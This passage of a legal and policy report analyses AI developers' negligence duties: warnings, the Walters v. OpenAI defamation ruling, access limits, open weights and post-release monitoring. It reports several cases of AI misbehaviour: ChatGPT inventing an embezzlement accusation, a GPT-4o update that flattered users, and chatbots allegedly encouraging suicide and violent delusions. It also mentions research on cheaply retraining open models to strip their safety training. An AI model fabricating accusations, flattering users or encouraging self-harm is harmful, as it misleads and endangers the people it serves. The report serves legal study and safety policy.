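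The developer must notify deployers of significant updates within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough only if the developer tells each deployer directly that it has published them. It must keep version numbers, change logs and copies of its notices for at least three years. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The list leaves out medical devices and most services that suppliers provide to hospitals, but it includes hiring tools.

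The Act also rewards developers that comply. If the Toronto company supplied the required documents and the retailer used the tool for something the company never intended, the company is exempt from the ban on contract terms that shift liability for discrimination.

Colorado requires developers to disclose known limitations but not how they tested the system, so a developer that has tested very little has few limitations to disclose. Negligence law is stricter here because it also covers dangers that the developer should have discovered.

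### Failure to warn

In a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person argues that a product lacked an adequate warning of a danger its maker knew or should have known about. The product may otherwise work as designed.

Courts have long rejected vague warnings. Anggadol (2026), in *Duty to warn*, recounts *Lambert v. Lastoplex Chemicals* (1972), in which an engineer was sealing his basement floor with a fast-drying lacquer. Vapour reached a pilot light in the next room and exploded. Three labels on the cans warned that the lacquer was flammable, but unlike a competitor's label, none mentioned pilot lights. The Supreme Court of Canada held the maker liable. The buyer's engineering training was no defence, because general expertise isn't knowledge of the particular danger. Like the labels on those cans, the warning "AI can make mistakes" is true but too general, since it doesn't tell a radiologist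 which scans to look at again.

Makers of medical products often can't reach the patient. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most American states accept, they can satisfy their duty to warn by warning the doctor. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the conditions for relying on the rule in *Hollis v. Dow Corning Corp* (1995).

Susan Hollis received silicone breast implants in 1983. Her surgeon didn't warn her that they could rupture, and she later trained as a baker, work that required vigorous arm and chest movements. One implant ruptured, and she needed further operations, including a mastectomy. Dow had told doctors in 1976 that "abnormal squeezing or trauma" could cause a rupture, but it didn't warn them until 1985 that ordinary activities such as exercise could too. By then it had received 78 reports of unexplained ruptures. Anggadol counts 54 before Hollis's 1983 operation.

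The judges agreed that Dow could warn the surgeon instead of the patient. But warning the doctor protects a manufacturer only if the doctor's knowledge "approximates that of the manufacturer", and Dow had withheld much of what it knew. Dow argued that it had nothing definite to report while the ruptures remained unexplained. The majority replied that Dow should have been concerned precisely because they were unexplained. That reasoning applies well to AI, since developers often see a pattern of failures long before they can explain it.

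The court split five to two over causation. The majority held that Hollis didn't have to prove that her surgeon would have passed on a better warning. The dissenters thought she did, since otherwise nobody could know whether Dow's failure to give one had made any difference. California has since taken a position closer to the dissent. *Petitioner's Motion for Judicial Notice* (Esfandiari, Alarcon and Wisner, 2022) presented *Hollis* to the California Supreme Court on behalf of a patient suing a device maker. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), that court held that a patient can succeed by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment.

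*Hollis* doesn't bind English courts, but according to Mandagere, the UKJT drafters cite it as an example of how liability can be split between a doctor and the supplier of a medical product. The radiologist in the hospital example is a natural intermediary. The software company has a good defence if it discloses the weakness on scarred lungs and the radiologist ignores it. But a radiologist who is told only the overall 92% isn't a "learned" intermediary in the relevant sense.

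The rule works less well further up the value chain. A software company that can't examine a foundation model knows only what the developer chose to reveal, which weakens the developer's defence that it warned the company. But the software company can't simply blame the model either. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers whose equipment needed other suppliers' asbestos parts to work as intended had to warn of the danger if they had reason to know of it and no reason to think users would realise it. The ruling covers only maritime law, but the equipment is much like an application that can't run without somebody else's model.

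Consumer chatbots usually have no intermediary between the developer and the user. Someone who asks one about chest pain has no doctor in the conversation, so the developer has to warn that person directly.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The best-known American ruling on AI disclaimers concerns harm to reputation rather than physical injury. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. He then gave it a link to the document, and it answered that it couldn't read documents online. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a false summary in which Mark Walters, described as the foundation's treasurer, was accused of embezzling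 its money.

The lawsuit made no such accusation against Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within about 90 minutes that the summary was wrong, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

In January 2024 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County let the claim proceed, without giving reasons, in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three separate grounds, which ended the case without a trial.

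The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken it as fact. The disclaimers mattered most here. OpenAI warned users in its terms that output might be inaccurate and that they must check it, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT produced fabricated information.

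The second ground was fault. Georgia law compares the defendant with a reasonable publisher, and Walters offered no evidence of what procedures such a publisher would have followed or how OpenAI fell short. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters didn't rebut this. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that his lawyer instead argued that a prudent person wouldn't release a system that makes up falsehoods about people. The judge answered that this would be strict liability, not negligence. She added that Walters, as a public figure, had to meet the higher standard of actual malice and hadn't.

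The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that he had suffered none, and he hadn't requested a correction, which Georgia law requires plaintiffs to do before claiming punitive damages.

Commentators disagree about what the ruling means. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the firm that won the case for OpenAI, calls it precedent-setting. A commentary from the think tank AEI argues that the ruling gives AI companies a welcome incentive to disclose their products' faults and reduce errors. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, is more doubtful, arguing that such a weak case can offer only limited lessons and that OpenAI is large enough to set, in effect, the industry standard by which courts then judge it. Smaller developers may be unable to match that standard.

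Goldman's concern is justified, but the judge didn't hold that leading the industry is always enough. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, Walters could have argued that the whole industry was lagging, if he had produced evidence of a practical precaution that OpenAI had omitted. For example, because ChatGPT had at first replied that it couldn't read the linked document, an expert might have shown that OpenAI could have made it keep giving that answer at little expense. Nobody put such evidence before the court, so the judge found only that Walters hadn't proved a breach.

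Walters also argued that the disclaimers showed how well OpenAI knew its output was unreliable, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. In an ordinary negligence case, a disclaimer is good evidence that the developer foresaw the danger, but it doesn't establish what the developer should have done about it.

The ruling comes from a county trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges. It also depends on the reader not having believed the output and the claimant having lost nothing. The reader's disbelief matters only in defamation, where the harm depends on what the reader believes. If a diagnostic tool misses a patient's tumour, the patient is just as ill whether or not the software carried a disclaimer, and has probably never seen it.

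English law is similarly cautious about disclaimers. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT drafters think a company is less likely to be responsible for a chatbot's statements if it clearly labels them as AI-generated and says nobody has reviewed them. The company may still be making implied claims about how it developed and tested the chatbot. No business in England can use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

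### What developers disclose and whether warnings work

Developers' disclosure has worsened by at least one measure. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored major developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall reflects new questions and newly included companies, so it doesn't prove that every developer became more secretive. But the spread shows that much fuller disclosure is possible, which could matter to a court deciding what a reasonable developer would have published.

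Developers publish even less information about agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 widely used agents. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. A company that wants to use one of these agents usually can't learn from public documents how often the agent does something harmful.

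Warnings in models' output have also become rarer. Sonali Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models medical questions and images. About 26% of language models' answers to the medical questions carried a medical disclaimer in 2022, compared with 1% in 2025. Warnings are still useful even though models became more accurate over that period, because people have more reason to rely on an accurate model and are less likely to notice when it is wrong.

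The wording of such warnings affects whether they change what people do. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some of its mistakes. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

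A disclaimer attached to every answer is of limited use. It doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so it can't help users tell good advice from bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic problems and estimation tasks. Participants answered alone, saw a model's advice and answered again. A disclaimer and two other interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice, but generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad.

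Both experiments used online volunteers with little at stake, so professionals might respond differently. Still, the results support showing warnings only when the system is likely to be wrong. A developer can do this only if it has measured when the system tends to make errors.

### When a warning is not enough

Suppose the scan-reading tool performs badly on children, and using it on them would cause $500,000 of expected harm a year across the fifty hospitals. The developer adds a clear warning, which costs almost nothing and prevents 60% of this harm. Busy staff overlook the warning in the remaining cases, leaving $200,000 of expected harm a year. The patient's age is already in each scan's file, so the developer could spend $20,000 a year to make the tool refuse children's scans and prevent nearly all the remaining harm.

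Under the Hand formula, the developer must add the block as well as the warning, because the block costs $20,000 and prevents almost $200,000 of harm that the warning does not. Staff should have read the instructions, and their carelessness may reduce what the developer has to pay. It doesn't justify omitting the block, though, because it was foreseeable and the block would have worked anyway. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American product liability law, likewise says that a warning that leaves much of a danger in place is no substitute for designing the danger out of the product when the maker can reasonably do so.

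If the fix is expensive or takes away something useful, however, reasonable care may require only a specific warning, shown beside each affected scan, until the developer has a better model. Making the tool reliable on scarred lungs might require years of new data, and blocking those scans would deprive patients of a tool that still finds 70% of their small tumours, some of which a tired radiologist would miss.

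## Developers: deciding who gets access and to what

Blocking children's scans limits what the scan-reading tool does for every user. Its maker can also limit who uses it, for example by selling only to hospitals that employ radiologists, and would lose a few sales at most. Deciding who gets access is harder for a foundation model developer, because a model that helps a hospital find security flaws in its own network can also help a criminal break in.

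### From internal use to downloadable weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and alter it. If the developer keeps them private, other people can only send requests to the developer's machines, through a website or a programming interface. A developer has several options between keeping a model entirely in-house and publishing its weights.

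| Who gets access | What the developer can still do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Watch, change or stop everything | Most outside scrutiny |
| Vetted partners | Choose each partner, set contract terms, withdraw access | Control over partners' staff and security |
| Identity-checked customers | Trace misuse, ban a person, vary the limits | Close knowledge of each customer |
| Anyone, through an interface | Filter requests, cap use, update or withdraw the model | Knowing who most users are |
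| Anyone, as downloadable weights | Publish warnings and better versions | Filters, monitoring, bans and recall |

Developers lose the most control when they let people download a model's weights. Suppose a developer discovers that its chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users to harm themselves. A developer that hosts the model can retrain it that week and direct those users to a helpline in the meantime. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Some developers also let customers retrain a hosted model, which can remove its safeguards, but the developer can look for such attempts and cut the customer off.

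In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually. In 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of its GPT-2 language model first and held back the larger ones because it feared misuse. Ramakrishnan describes a more targeted approach, in which companies that run critical infrastructure get a model early so they can repair their systems before attackers can use the model. A gradual release also gives the developer time to learn what the model can do, because users often find better ways to draw out its abilities than the developer's own testers did.

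### Checking identity, purpose and age

Identity checks make bans harder to evade, though they can't reveal what someone intends. In June 2025 OpenAI deactivated the ChatGPT account of a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months later. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Asking every ChatGPT user for a passport would heavily burden many harmless people. Checking new accounts against the phone numbers, payment details and devices of banned users would be much less of a burden, though a determined person can change all three.

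Stricter checks are easier to justify for more dangerous functions. Under the scheme OpenAI announced in February 2026, individuals can verify their identity to use its models for high-risk cybersecurity work, companies can request access for whole teams, and some researchers can apply to an invitation-only programme.

A purpose check can also limit what an approved user receives. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a planned programme that would give biology researchers Claude Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity restrictions. A dishonest biologist, or someone who stole a biologist's password, would then get access to only part of what the model can do.

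Age checks matter most for companion chatbots. In October 2025 Character.AI, the defendant in *Garcia*, announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. The company cited news reports and regulators' questions about how such chats might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly. No law required the ban, though the company was facing lawsuits.

Such a ban works only as well as the age check used to enforce it. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, a tenth of them under 18, and its developer uses software that estimates age from people's behaviour. If the software catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it would block 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. A careful developer would let the wrongly blocked adults prove their age, but would then have to protect the documents they sent, or pay a specialist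 to check them.

The AI LEAD Act, the federal bill on developers' duties, would presume that a product's risks are not obvious to users under 18. That would make it harder for a developer to argue that a teenager should have known better. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* warns that the bill could needlessly hold back useful AI. That could happen if, for example, developers found it cheaper to exclude all teenagers than to make a product safe for them.

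### Limits on functions, speed and theft

A developer can let everyone use a model but restrict its most dangerous functions. Fable 5 can pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expects this in fewer than 5% of sessions. For a service with a million sessions a day, that could still mean nearly 50,000 diverted sessions, many from students or nurses with innocent questions. But these people get an answer from a slightly less capable model instead of a refusal, so the burden of each mistake is small.

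Rate limits cap how much one account can do in a given time. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to far more computers. A cap of a few hundred messages a day would rarely affect a dentist who sends appointment reminders, but it would slow the criminal considerably. Caps also slow people who try thousands of wordings to get past a safeguard. They work poorly if one person can open many accounts, so they depend partly on identity checks.

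None of these limits would restrict someone who stole a copy of the weights. Ramakrishnan therefore counts poor security among the ways a developer can enable misuse, whether the threat comes from insiders, outside attackers or hostile states. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, recommends keeping all copies on a few closely controlled systems and reducing the number of people who can access them.

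The large size of a model's weights helps the developer protect them. A thief could copy a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at ten megabytes per second, the copy would take about 28 hours, which gives security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. How much security a developer owes depends on what a thief could do with the model. A small company's appointment scheduler needs ordinary commercial security, whereas a model that can attack power grids needs protection against theft by governments.

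### The strongest cyber models in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. It gave the model to nearly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to the announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. It later invited about 150 more organisations, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports.

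A head start for defenders seems well worth having. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known flaw in a widely used operating system, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Many organisations take weeks to install a security update.

Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. On 9 June it released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 went, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group that Anthropic calls "cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers".

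The company made those decisions itself, but on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. They returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A request leaves a company some choice, though perhaps not much when the same government has just forced another company to withdraw its models.

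In a negligence case, it matters whether a company restricted a dangerous model voluntarily or under an order. A company that does so voluntarily shows that the precaution is practical, much as the one tug company that supplied radios did in *The T.J. Hooper*. Someone injured by a rival's unrestricted model could use that as evidence. Obeying an order does not show that the precaution is practical. When an order ends, the developer still has to decide carefully whom to serve, because the end of the order does not prove that the model is safe.

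### When a supplier answers for someone else's misuse

Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The criminal is to blame but may be impossible to find, so the family sues the developer.

In England the family would probably lose. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the drafters compare AI companies with a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer knows that some people will misuse its knives, but a criminal's independent decision to stab someone usually breaks the chain of causation. The drafters make exceptions for AI that was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards and, Pinsent Masons reports, for misuse the company could and should have stopped.

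The comparison with a knife maker fits downloadable weights better than a hosted model. A knife maker can't take a knife back, but the host of a model supplies it with every request and can stop at any time. This difference could encourage developers to publish their weights in the hope of escaping liability for misuse they can no longer prevent. Courts can avoid this by asking whether it was careless to give up that control.

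American law also protects most ordinary sales. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* notes that courts don't require car dealers to check whether their customers have driving licences, and warns against letting juries decide in case after case whether a shop should have screened its buyers. Ramakrishnan argues similarly that releasing a model that teaches programming very well isn't careless merely because one beginner uses what they learned to steal from digital wallets. But Ramakrishnan rejects as indefensible the view that developers should never be liable for misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case at the other extreme, in which a company releases a powerful model without evaluating how people could misuse it or adding reasonable safeguards, and someone uses it to build a destructive computer worm that they couldn't have built otherwise.

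A supplier's position is much weaker if it had reason to distrust a particular customer. Under the doctrine of **negligent entrustment**, someone who hands over something can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend.

*Delana v. CED Sales* (2016) shows how much a warning can matter. A Missouri woman phoned a gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold her daughter a gun, and within about an hour the daughter had killed her father. Missouri's Supreme Court allowed the mother's negligent entrustment claim to proceed, and the shop later settled.

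A plaintiff in California is trying to apply the doctrine to a chatbot. Negligent entrustment is the first claim in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), she alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated her former boyfriend's account in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that an employee restored it the next day. She also alleges that OpenAI left his access in place after she told it in November that he was using ChatGPT to stalk her.

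If the allegations are true, OpenAI had the kind of specific warning that the gun shop had, and unlike the gun shop it could have taken the product back. The claim still faces serious obstacles. The doctrine developed around physical objects, so a court would have to decide whether it covers access to an online service. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that most of the plaintiff's claims will succeed, partly because the harm appears to be emotional rather than physical. It also raises the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts have repeatedly rejected negligence claims over violence blamed on films, songs or video games, and one appeals court thought that weighing the benefits of speech against its harms was too vague a test to be constitutional.

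The free speech objection is strongest when the harm comes from a chatbot's words. It seems weaker when a model has run code that broke into a hospital's network, because the family would be complaining about what the model did. The physical injury would also remove the first obstacle. But a developer that had no warning about the criminal could still argue, as OpenAI does in the Florida State University case, that it couldn't have known what the user planned.

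### What restrictions cost

Every restriction on access keeps out some people who would have used the model well. Glasswing's early partners included large technology, cloud, security and financial companies. A volunteer who maintains small but widely used software may need the model just as much and have nobody to apply on their behalf. If attackers get a similar model elsewhere, the restrictions will mainly hurt defenders.

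Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, with no way to opt out, and warns that safety monitoring and possible government access to the data are now closely linked. A law firm that has promised clients it will delete their information sooner may be unable to use the model.

The developer bears only a small part of these costs, and when it grants access, part of the benefit goes to other people. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability rests on these benefits to others, which should also count in judging whether a release was careful. If restricting a model costs the developer $1m in sales and costs hospitals and programmers $20m in lost uses, the burden of the restriction under the Hand formula is $21m.

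This is right in principle but easy to abuse. Benefits spread across millions of people are hard to measure, and a company that wants to release a model will tend to estimate them generously. The people harmed by misuse may also receive none of the benefits. A developer that cites public benefits to justify a release should therefore have to support its estimate with the same quality of evidence it would demand for the harms.

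### Open weights

Downloadable weights offer benefits that an interface cannot. Researchers studying a model's inner workings usually need to inspect and alter its weights, so open release lets academics study safety without a large company's permission. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, which keeps patients' records in the building, and can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes. Ramakrishnan adds that open models may reduce the power of a few large companies, and thinks that even someone who wants all foundation model development to stop could reasonably favour opening some models while it continues.

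Supporters also argue that the relevant risk is the marginal one, meaning the harm people could do with an open model but not with a search engine or existing open models. For many small models this is probably close to zero. If so, developers can reasonably publish them with little more than ordinary testing.

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that special treatment for open-source developers rests on the discredited idea that charities should be immune from claims by the people they injure. A charity can be held liable for giving away spoiled food, and in Choi's view a developer that gives away a model also owes due care.

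Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, which is the strongest reason to demand more care. Suppose a model will be useful for two years, and open weights would bring an extra $5m a year to its developer and $40m a year to everyone else, compared with access through an interface. There is a 5% chance that the model has an undiscovered dangerous ability, which would cause $2bn of harm if the weights were public. The expected harm is $100m and the total benefit is $90m, so the developer shouldn't publish the weights now.

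Suppose instead that the developer first offers the model through an interface for six months. If the model has the dangerous ability, there is a four in five chance that users would reveal it in that time, and the developer could then block it before it did much harm. The trial delays $22.5m of benefits but prevents $80m of expected harm, so reasonable care requires it. If the six months pass and users find nothing, the chance of a hidden danger falls to about 1% and the expected harm to about $21m. The remaining 18 months of open access are worth $67.5m, so publishing the weights is now reasonable. If the developer had counted only its own $7.5m, it would have concluded that publishing them was unreasonable.

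The conclusion also depends on whether safeguards survive release, and so far most haven't. Gade, Lermen and colleagues showed in *BadLlama* (2024) that people could cheaply retrain an open model to remove its safety training. Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist retraining, but Ramakrishnan judges that they have not yet succeeded and may never.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that models trained this way withstood much more retraining than models with safeguards added afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But the models could still use dangerous information if they were given it, for instance through a search tool. The method probably works better for biology than for hacking, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing it.

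A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should judge the model by what it can do once someone has removed its safeguards and given it better tools. If the model would be too dangerous to offer through an interface in that state, its safeguards are a poor reason to publish the weights.

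## Developers: monitoring after release and acting on danger signs

No test before release can show how the scan-reading tool will perform on a scanner that hospitals buy two years later. Suppose the new scanner makes the tool miss one extra tumour a year at each of fifty hospitals. No single hospital would notice a pattern, but a developer that collected fault reports from all of them would see fifty similar misses. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ability to spot and correct such patterns, so courts can expect more of one that hosts its model and keeps that ability.

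### From a signal to a correction

Developers can find signs of danger in users' complaints, deployers' fault reports, records of conversations and messages from people who say that a user is harming them. There are too many conversations for people to read, so software picks out the ones that may be dangerous. Trained reviewers then read enough of each to judge whether, for example, the user is planning a crime or writing a novel about one. They can direct the user to a helpline, restrict or suspend the account, or contact a relative or the police. Engineers look for any fault in the model that contributed to the problem, correct it and test the correction. The developer also reports serious incidents to regulators and affected customers.

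OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes one such correction. With help from more than 170 clinicians, the company retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automatic grader found that 91% of the new model's answers met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% of the previous model's. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce failures, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians agreed about what counted as a good answer only 71% to 77% of the time, so some apparent failures may be matters of opinion.

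American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a developer's later fix to prove earlier carelessness, because developers might then avoid fixes that could look like admissions. Plaintiffs can, however, use a fix to rebut a developer's claim that none was feasible.

Makers of ordinary products have limited duties after a sale. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller who learns of a substantial danger should warn customers if it can identify them, they probably don't know of the danger, a warning would reach them in time to be useful, and the risk justifies the burden of warning them. It usually needn't recall the product unless a government orders it to. These limits make sense for a company that sold toasters ten years ago to people it may be unable to trace. A developer that hosts its model can warn every user on screen and replace a faulty version overnight, so it has to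 do more under the Hand formula.

A developer can also withdraw a version completely. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. But withdrawal can also harm users. When the company removed GPT-4o altogether that August, so many people objected that it soon restored the model for paying customers. A hospital that has validated one version of a tool may also be worse off with a replacement it hasn't tested. A careful developer therefore keeps the previous version ready, gives a new one to a small share of users first and tells deployers what has changed.

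### How often an alarm is right

OpenAI estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, though it warns that this figure may change materially as its methods improve. Suppose the same rate applies to a chatbot with a million weekly users, and its detector flags 99% of the users who show such signs (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

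| | Users who show signs | Users who don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,485 | 9,985 | 11,470 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 988,515 | 988,530 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 13% of the flagged users (1,485 of 11,470) are true cases. The detector is rarely wrong about any one person, but users who show no signs outnumber those who do by about 666 to 1. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

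The developer could set the detector to raise fewer alarms. If it flagged 80% of the true cases and 0.1% of other users, about 55% of its alarms would be right, but it would miss 300 people a week instead of 15.

The right response to an alarm depends largely on how much it harms someone who didn't need it. With 6.7 false alarms for each true one, responding to everybody flagged does more good than harm only if the average benefit to a person at risk is more than 6.7 times the average harm to a person who isn't. Showing a helpline number easily meets this condition, because a novelist flagged by mistake loses only a few seconds. Moving the conversation to a model that handles such subjects more reliably also meets it. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began doing this in 2025. Sending the police to 11,470 homes a week almost certainly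 doesn't meet the condition. Suspending every flagged account is also hard to justify, since a suicidal user would lose a chatbot that may have been giving them helpline numbers.

Human review makes stronger responses reasonable. Suppose reviewers judge 95% of the flagged conversations correctly, whether or not the user is at risk. They would confirm 1,411 true cases and 499 false ones, so about 74% of the confirmed cases would be real. This estimate is optimistic, because reviewers will often misjudge the same conversations as the software. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 24 full-time staff for every million users. Since about a quarter of the confirmed cases would still be mistakes, a developer would do better to contact someone the user has chosen in advance, and to call the police only when the danger looks immediate. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would let users name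 such trusted contacts.

### What plaintiffs say developers failed to do

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of the California cases in January (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026), and the group had grown to 33 by 1 December (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The accounts below are allegations unless a ruling or settlement is mentioned.

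**Protecting children in distress.** In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia alleged that Character.AI did nothing effective when her 14-year-old son wrote about suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but in May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument so early in the case. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, settled with her in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

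In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine say that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that he mentioned suicide 213 times and that OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI responds that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk for years before he used it, and that it didn't cause his death. OpenAI also points out that its terms prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. PC Gamer reports that the family's lawyer calls this an attempt to blame everyone else, including Adam. The San Francisco court is coordinating the case with others.

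OpenAI's point about causation is a serious one for a jury, but its other two are weaker. A user in crisis will predictably break a rule against discussing self-harm, so the rule can't replace a safeguard. A hundred referrals to a helpline are evidence of some care, but after the first few had failed, repeating them was unlikely to help much. A reasonable developer would at some point have tried something different, such as stopping the discussion of methods or asking a person to review the account.

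**Keeping a dangerous user out.** Jane Doe alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI restored her stalker's access to ChatGPT, and that the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" when an employee reviewed it. She alleges that OpenAI later called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then took no action. Among other things, she wants a rule that staff can't reverse a safety flag without a documented review. This would take little staff time, since a second reviewer would need only minutes for each of the few accounts that the system closes over mass-casualty weapons.

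OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. Doe sued the next day. On 13 April a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that OpenAI had suggested at an earlier hearing that an injunction might affect the user's right to free speech. The temporary order protected Doe while the case continued, but it wasn't a finding that OpenAI had been negligent.

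**Interrupting violent delusions.** Two suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop one of the suits. In a newer suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the chatbot allegedly encouraged a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a plan to murder him.

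**Telling the public the truth about safety.** On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly allege that the company described ChatGPT as safe when it knew otherwise (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also allege that it tested new models too little and collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, and some want limits on self-improving models (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

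*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no system can be perfect and that its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers go further than those of many rivals. These suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, under which a state can often win by proving deception, without showing that carelessness caused a particular injury. Developers may therefore learn little from them about how closely they must monitor users.

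### Warning victims or the police

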